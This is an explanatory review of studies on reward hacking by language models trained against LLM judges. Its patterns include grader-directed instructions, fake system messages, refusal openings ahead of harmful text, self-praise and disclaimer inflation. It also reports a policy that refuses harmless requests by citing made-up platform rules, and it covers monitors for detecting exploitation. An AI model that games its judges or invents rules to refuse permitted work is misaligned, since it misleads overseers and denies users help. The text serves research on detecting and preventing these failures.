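Qwen's second reward uses penalties. A reply that the guard labels unsafe scores −10 or lower, a refusal scores −5 or lower, and any other reply gets its helpfulness score. If a cue passed 19.9% of the time, a harmful reply would need a helpfulness score above about 15 to beat a refusal on average, assuming the penalties are exactly −10 and −5:

$$0.199\,h-0.801\times10>-5\quad\Rightarrow\quad h>15.1$$

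With this reward, the chatbot refused only 5.3% of the time. One independent judge rated 86.5% of its replies safe and another rated 98.1% safe. The same two judges were 17 points apart before training, so this gap is not evidence that the chatbot had learned to mislead a judge.

Another approach is to split the reward by prompt type. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards only safety on harmful prompts, and task completion on harmless and ambiguous ones. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) similarly gives its compliance reward only on prompts classed as sensitive. This removes the incentive for hedged compliance on prompts labeled harmful, but a model would still be rewarded for complying with a harmful request that was mislabeled.

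### Predicting which pattern a policy exploits first

A policy's *propensity* for a pattern is how often it produces that pattern before training against the judge begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply this by the judge's false acceptance rate to get the pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{propensity}\times\text{false acceptance rate}$$

Their policy generated 256 replies per training step, so they also multiplied by 256 and reported exposure as the expected number of rewarded replies per step. They hypothesized that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

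The experiment used mathematics problems, with quality judges that compared the policy's answer with a known correct one. The 14 patterns are all empty answers. They include a lone punctuation mark, random characters, an opener that announces reasoning and then stops, an instruction to the grader, and a claim of authority that the answer is correct. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 replies.

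Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated the shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. This let them vary propensity independently of the judges' weaknesses. They measured the false acceptance rates by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

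The 36 main runs used seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Four judges each had three runs on hard problems and three on easy ones, the other three each had three runs on hard problems, and three control runs had no seeding. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight replies to each of 32 problems per step. A pattern counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

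The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, recorded before training, picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first. For the 24 runs with the first four judges, the last column gives the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one.

| Measure | Correct in the 12 runs | Exploited pattern ranked higher |
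|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 97.4% |
| False acceptance rate | 6 | 93.7% |
| Propensity | 2 | 84.7% |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest false acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. The false acceptance rate alone separated exploited from unexploited patterns nearly as well as exposure did, since a policy can't gain reward from a pattern that the judge rejects. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no exploitation occurred in its runs. Exposure is most useful for choosing among patterns that a judge accepts.

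The judges' accuracy on the policy's normal answers did not predict how often the policy would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate on those answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that this judge was built from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other did so on 13%.

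Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, with the starting step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. According to the fitted curve, exploitation would begin around step 138 at an exposure of 2 and around step 67 at an exposure of 4. This fits the idea that exploitation begins after a pattern has been rewarded a certain number of times, although the observed number varied from 234 to 804.

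The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. A separate test of whether larger seeded shares led to more exploitation did not quite reach significance (p = 0.056).

### Two patterns, blocked patterns and later takeovers

The seeded answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, which is very unlike ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the judge accepted the other more often. The percentages in the table are false acceptance rates.

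| Exploited first | Exposure | Other pattern | Exposure | Predicted step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority (61%) | 3.33 | Unsupported claim of correctness (90%) | 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Claim of authority (61%) | 3.37 | Unsupported claim of correctness (90%) | 0.89 | 81 | 50 |
| Lone bracket (69%) | 4.33 | Reasoning opener (86%) | 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Lone bracket (69%) | 4.55 | Reasoning opener (86%) | 1.24 | 59 | 40 |
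| Unsupported claim of correctness (90%) | 3.23 | Fake system message (30%) | 1.43 | 84 | 60 |
| Unsupported claim of correctness (90%) | 3.66 | Fake system message (30%) | 1.55 | 74 | 50 |

Exposure predicted the right pattern in every run. The false acceptance rate alone would have predicted the wrong one in the first four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the last two. Exploitation always began earlier than the central prediction but within the predicted range. In every run, the winning pattern had more than twice the exposure of the other, so these runs show little about cases where the two exposures are close.

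In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run but added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after noticing a loophole. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false acceptance rate predicted it in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited another pattern, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Filtering out a single phrase may therefore delay exploitation only briefly if the judge has other weaknesses.

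The one wrong prediction, that a fake system message would spread, shows a limit of exposure. The judge accepted the fake message 30% of the time, but it was already accepting 26% of the policy's replies overall. The fake message therefore had little advantage over an average reply and did not spread.

The same comparison with the average explains why one pattern can later replace another. In the first four runs in the table, the judge accepted the other pattern more often than the one that spread first. In three of them, the other pattern took over by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. At the start, either pattern earned much more than the average reply, so the one that collected rewards faster spread first. Once a pattern with 61% acceptance fills most groups, the average is close to 61%. Replies with that pattern then have almost no advantage, while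 replies with a pattern accepted 90% of the time still have one. In the fourth run, the policy had already stopped producing the other pattern, so it could not recover.

Rarer misleading cues therefore matter for safety training too. A rarer phrase that misleads the judge more reliably than the most common cue could replace that cue later, as long as the policy still writes the phrase sometimes.

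### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

With the first four judges, exploitation occurred in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems. It occurred in none of the 12 matching runs on easy problems, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. The untrained policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones.

Part of the reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight replies in a group, giving each accepted reply 1 and each rejected reply 0. The mean is *q* and the sample standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), so an accepted reply has the advantage

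$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of replies early in training, which gives each accepted reply an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted around 64%, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. The judges accepted the empty answers equally often on both kinds of problem, but the advantage from each acceptance was about 2.6 times as large on the hard ones.

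That ratio understates the difference, because it leaves out the replies that the judge rejects. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage of a pattern with false acceptance rate *a* is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a pattern with 61% acceptance, this quantity is about 1.0 when *q* is 0.2 and slightly below zero when *q* is 0.64. On easy problems, such a pattern earns less than the policy's ordinary answers, so training should make it rarer. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, and the product ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

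The hard and easy problems also came from partly different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The gap in advantage remained within a single collection, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on problems from one collection alone.

The policy learns to give an empty answer that the judges accept 61% of the time, even though they accept nearly all correct answers. The likely reason is that the policy has to work out a correct answer separately for each problem, while the same empty answer can earn a reward on any of them.

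In safety training, a prompt is "hard" in this sense if few of the policy's replies earn the full reward. Harmful requests are easy under a safety reward alone for any policy that can refuse, but adding a helpfulness reward can make them hard. In the worked example, neither an honest refusal nor plain compliance can earn both points, but a harmful reply that the safety judge wrongly rates as safe earns both. A cue should spread fastest on such prompts, though Lyu and colleagues did not test safety judges.

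### Applying exposure to disclaimers

Suppose that 5% of a policy's replies contain harmful text with a misleading cue, and that the policy writes 256 replies per step. The table combines the assumed 5% with flip rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, and uses each flip rate as an approximate false acceptance rate.

| Cue and judge | Flip rate | Rewarded replies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal opening, GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric | 19.9% | 2.5 |
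| Claim of a university course, Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 1.6 |
| Disclaimer, GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric | 2.8% | 0.4 |
| Refusal opening, GPT-4o-mini with the shorter rubric | 1.7% | 0.2 |

In the main runs on mathematics, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. Only the refusal opening under the general rubric exceeds that level, and an ordinary disclaimer is far below it. But the figure comes from one small model, one set of training settings and seeded patterns, and nobody has shown that it applies to safety training. Even on mathematics it is not a firm limit, because the patterns that took over later had started below it.

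Whether a cue becomes more common also depends on the average reward. If the safety verdict is the only reward and the judge already passes half of the policy's replies, replies with a cue that passes 19.9% of the time get less than the average reward. The cue should then become rarer, even with 2.5 rewarded replies per step. That exposure is a concern mainly when the judge passes few other replies, or when a helpfulness reward lifts the total for replies with the cue above the average.

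The 5% is also a guess. Chatbots write cautiously even without seeding, but how often may depend on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies to mental-health questions from 41 models. Many models gave patients and caregivers hedged, simplified advice, but gave clinicians something closer to a professional consultation. Most replies were presumably legitimate advice, so the study doesn't show how often cautious wording accompanies harmful text.

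Two other studies come closer to that combination. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes replies to risky dieting questions that begin with a warning or a recommendation to see a specialist, then give dietary advice that is often unsafe. These replies fall under partial refusals, which were uncommon. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied fully with 17% of harmful requests and partially with another 4%. These results suggest that harmful text with a cue occurs naturally and that its frequency depends heavily on the model, although neither partial refusal nor partial compliance is the same thing.

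The policy's starting habits could therefore matter a lot. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps in their three control runs, which had no seeded patterns, because the policy hardly ever wrote an empty answer. Fluent wrong answers are much more common. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that policies without seeding gained more acceptance from judges that had no reference answer, with no detectable improvement in accuracy. Disclaimers are probably closer to fluent wrong answers than to a lone bracket, since chatbots already write them.

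Even an accurate estimate of propensity may not predict when exploitation begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. A policy that exploited a loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half of its replies. That point came earlier with more replies per prompt and when prompts were ordered from easy to hard. It also depended on the learning rate and varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Lyu and colleagues kept such settings the same throughout their main runs, so their results are better evidence about which pattern spreads first under one training recipe than about how soon it would spread under another.

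## What models trained against judges have learned to write

Training against LLM judges has taught models to praise their own answers, end with reassuring phrases and refuse harmless requests. In one medical experiment, a model also learned to write many more disclaimers. This is the closest case to the safety cues described earlier, but the rubric asked for disclaimers, so the model could earn the reward without misleading the judge. None of the experiments described here shows a model adopting disclaimers because they make harmful text look safe to a safety judge. Qwen trained a chatbot against its guard model, but refusal rates and safety ratings can't show whether disclaimers became more common.

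### Judges with a planted preference

It is usually hard to tell what a policy has learned from a judge, because nobody knows the true quality of each reply and a real judge has many preferences at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around both problems by planting a known preference. In their training environment, CHERRL, one language model grades each reply against a rubric and another checks it for a single feature. The reward is

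$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *r*<sub>clean</sub> is the rubric grade and *b* is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the reward rises while the clean grade stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the preference, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

The policy was a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, trained with GRPO on either general instructions or health questions. The planted preferences were for certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the reply itself, and a fixed three-part layout. Each of the eight combinations of preference and task had its own run.

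Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature have both passed their thresholds. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs and took the step that came up most often. The table shows that step and the range across all 12 pairs for the six runs in which exploitation occurred. The last column compares the trained model's score on a benchmark for its task with the score of a model trained on the clean grade alone.

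| Planted preference | Task | Start of exploitation (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Benchmark difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
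| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | −9.6 |

The policy did not exploit blessing phrases on general instructions or the three-part layout on health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that it wrote these patterns too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, which would fit the role of propensity in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good replies (clean grade above 0.5) and in the rest during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies. Exploitation generally started later in runs with a lower ratio. The rank correlation between the ratio and when exploitation started is about −0.83, just short of significance with only six runs.

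One explanation is that GRPO reinforces whole replies, so a phrase that often appears in good replies becomes more common even without a bonus for the phrase itself. But an odds ratio doesn't show how common a phrase is. Self-praise may have started late partly because the policy seldom wrote it.

If the explanation is right, a policy might learn to apologize from its honest refusals, well before it wrote an apology in front of harmful text. In the earlier invented example, 80% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe replies contain an apology, which gives an odds ratio of 36, far above any value in the table.

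Once exploitation had begun, the feature's incidence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the three-part layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring replies, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The layout was also the hardest feature to write. When Wang and colleagues asked the original model for each feature directly, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. Disclaimers are about as easy to write as a blessing phrase, so difficulty is unlikely to slow their spread.

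Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage, but scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, did not always reflect that damage. The self-praising model trained on general instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the new habits. The self-praising health model scored lower than its counterpart, at 8.5 against 10.6.

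These step counts don't estimate how soon a policy would learn to write a safety disclaimer. CHERRL gives the full bonus whenever it detects the feature, but a disclaimer misleads real judges only some of the time and makes some of them stricter.

### Finding the change in training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell when exploitation began from the prompts, replies and total rewards, without seeing the clean grade or the bonus. Their simplest monitor was a language model that read three replies, along with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It raised no alarm in any of the three health runs, and showing it the rewards did not help.

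An agent built on the same language model did much better. It could compare early replies with late ones, run its own calculations and narrow down when a pattern emerged. It found the exploitation in all six runs. In five of them, its estimate of when the exploitation began was within 16 steps of the reference date. In the run with the three-part layout, where the change was gradual, its estimate was 82 steps late. General coding agents also flagged every run, but their estimates were less accurate.

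The agent's advantage probably comes from comparing replies over time. A single reassuring closing looks like ordinary politeness, and the exploitation only becomes visible as the closing spreads to more replies. Each disclaimer may also be defensible on its own, so a developer could look for the habit by counting disclaimers at successive points in training. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

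### Disclaimers written for a medical rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied real judges with no planted preference. The main model they trained was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which answered medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and the training judge decided which ones a reply met. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one pair of runs, and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b was the judge in another.

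To check the rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, that took no part in training. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and calculated how many of those credits the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

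With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers from policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by almost the same amount as for the smaller policy, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

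A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was writing more misleading text. Real improvements become rarer as training goes on, and the judge's random errors then make up a larger share of the new credits. But the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini scored highest at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper gives the loss as 25%, but the scores in its table give 19%.)

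The judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times, and these mistakes had little to do with style. The judge accepted a reply that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the right claim. Each kind of mistake accounted for about a third. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. A model trained against these judges can gain credit through all three kinds of mistake by writing longer answers that touch on more topics.

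The medical run with gpt-oss-120b is the most relevant to disclaimers. The table compares the policy before and after training. The panel gave the ratings, from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubric.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met: disclaimers | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Criteria met: specific factual statements | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Criteria met: things to leave out | 59.4% | 53.0% |
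| Safety rating | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness rating | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Overall rating | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Average length (characters) | 2,086 | 5,778 |

Disclaimers increased more than any other kind of content the rubrics rewarded, but the panel did not rate the answers any safer. The safety rating fell by 0.15, too little to establish a decline from a single training run. But the panel's scale gave credit for appropriate caveats, so a large increase in useful disclaimers should have raised the rating. The pattern was the same on HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's answers met more of the disclaimer criteria (56.2%, up from 45.4%) but their safety rating barely moved, from 5.11 to 5.14.

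The longer answers may have offset any benefit from the disclaimers. For a given question, the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (0.03) in versions that met more of the disclaimer criteria, but these versions tended to contain more false claims in total (a correlation of 0.19). A patient who read the whole answer would therefore meet more errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute much of this to the rubrics, which put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on things it should avoid. It is easier to list the warnings a good answer includes than all the ways an answer can go wrong. A policy can meet a criterion such as advising the user to see a doctor by adding one stock sentence to any reply. The run therefore shows that rewarding disclaimers can make them more common without making advice safer. It doesn't show that disclaimers mislead a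 judge, because they did meet the rubric's criteria.

### Refusals that earn high marks

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to exploit. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The scoring instructions covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, accuracy and following the request, so safety was part of what the judges scored.

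Every policy trained against a direct judge eventually exploited it. Scores from the training judge approached the maximum while scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the exploitation.

The reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. Scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but when Liu and colleagues read the replies of the Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. In one example, a user asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success. The policy refused, cited a platform rule, marked its reply as finished and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It then made up the text of a rule prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues checked more than 100 replies by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

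The policy also misled other judges. On Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained against a judge that compares two replies won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on a set of hard prompts. This second policy made up requirements that its own reply met and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

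The fake rule resembles the refusal opening that misled GPT-4o-mini in the wrapper experiment, but there harmful text followed the refusal. Here the policy did refuse, so a safety judge would be right to pass the reply. The judges' mistake was to give high marks to an unnecessary refusal.

This could undermine the reward for helpfulness, which discourages blanket refusal only if the helpfulness judge gives unnecessary refusals low marks. A model that justifies its refusals with made-up rules might earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness.

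A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict whether policies trained against it would score highly with gpt-oss-120b. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet only the reasoning judge's policies scored highly. The result depended on whether the small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had learned only from its scores exploited those judges in ordinary ways, and gpt-oss-120b gave them low scores. A judge that copies another model's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so the same tricks work on both.

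### Wrong answers with no cue at all

A policy can exploit a judge without stylistic tricks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang, who was not on the CHERRL team, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. Wang gave the judge the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and used its confidence that the answer was correct as the reward. The table shows the results for the half-billion-parameter policy, which answered 33% of test problems correctly before training. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers at the start.

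| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The accepted answers were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. In one, from a larger policy, every step is correct until the last sum, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41. The wording gives no sign of the error, so a filter for suspicious phrases would not catch it.

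Judges of similar size differed a lot, with the three that had seven or eight billion parameters accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers by the end of training. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Wang tested a competing explanation, that exploitation depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. If so, a judge with a larger advantage should resist exploitation for at least as long. The smaller policy's 3B judge had a larger advantage than the 7B judge of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, but it was fooled after about 26 steps instead of 90. A second planned comparison gave a result in the same direction. However, twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In all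 but one of them the judge was at least as large as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are much more capable than their judges.

In a control run, Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Training it against a judge produced no detectable gain with any of the judges, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve. The smaller policy did not improve detectably under either kind of reward.

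In safety training, the equivalent of a fluent wrong answer would be harmful text that a judge fails to recognise as harmful. A policy could learn to write more of it without adding disclaimers, so a developer who only counted disclaimers would miss the change.

### Telling a learned cue from safer behaviour

A falling rate of unsafe verdicts can mean that a model writes harmful text less often or that it has learned to disguise it. In the earlier example, a judge reported an unsafe rate of 29.4% for a model whose true rate was 30% and which used the cue in one unsafe reply in ten. Suppose the reported rate falls to 24.0% after training. The model could have produced this drop by putting the cue in every unsafe reply while its true unsafe rate stayed at 30%, or by lowering its true rate to 24.5% while still using the cue in one unsafe reply in ten.

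To tell whether training has made a policy's behaviour safer or only taught it a cue that sways the judge, researchers could take its replies to the same harmful requests before and after training, delete the disclaimers and apologies, and have people rate what remains. The behaviour has improved if the share of harmful replies has fallen, regardless of any change in wording, while an unchanged share means the policy has only learned the cue.

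The medical run is closer to the first outcome, because disclaimers became much more common but the advice became no safer. The policy with the made-up rules did change its behaviour, but by refusing harmless requests, which doesn't improve safety.

Counting disclaimers in successive versions of a commercial chatbot would be less informative. The count could rise because the developer changed its usage rules, collected different human preference data or trained against a new judge, and the count alone can't show which.

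### What developers have tried during training

A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. The remaining loss came largely from what the rubrics left out, which a better judge doesn't fix because it only applies the same incomplete rubric more faithfully. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what to avoid and updating the rubrics during training, but they did not test either.

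Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that gpt-oss-120b may be a less reliable judge than the medical run implied. In that run, its scores stayed close to the panel's for about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it gave high marks to made-up rules that a much smaller policy discovered after 700 or more steps of training against a different judge. The two experiments used different tasks and different amounts of data per step, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. But a judge whose scores stay close to a panel's in a short run may still have a weakness that a longer run would expose.

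Liu and colleagues tried several other remedies. They gave a direct judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b had written for each request, which improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not prevent exploitation. Penalising the model for moving too far from the original did not prevent exploitation either. They also rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the fake refusals, but it still failed to detect them. Warnings against invented citations had been more successful. The rewritten instructions may have failed because training had optimised the fake refusals against a judge with similar weaknesses.

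Another option is to monitor training with a second judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy's replies to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. The warning sign is a gap between their scores that widens during training. A constant gap, even a large one, may only mean that one judge scores more generously.

This method fails if both judges have the same weakness. As the policy learns to exploit it, both scores rise and the gap between them stays the same. This happened with the made-up rules, and a judge from another family would not necessarily have helped, since the rules also misled GPT-4.1.

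Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sample replies, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those replies without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\log P(\text{reply}\mid\text{question})-\log P(\text{reply}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The value is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the value stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to stop. But the value can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it kept improving to the end of the medical run, even though the panel, judging without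 the rubric, preferred the original model's answers.

To choose a second judge for disclaimers and false refusals, a developer could first test candidates with wrappers. GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a promising pair, because the refusal opening often misled the first but almost never the second. If a policy trained against GPT-4o-mini started opening harmful replies with a refusal, the two judges' scores should diverge.
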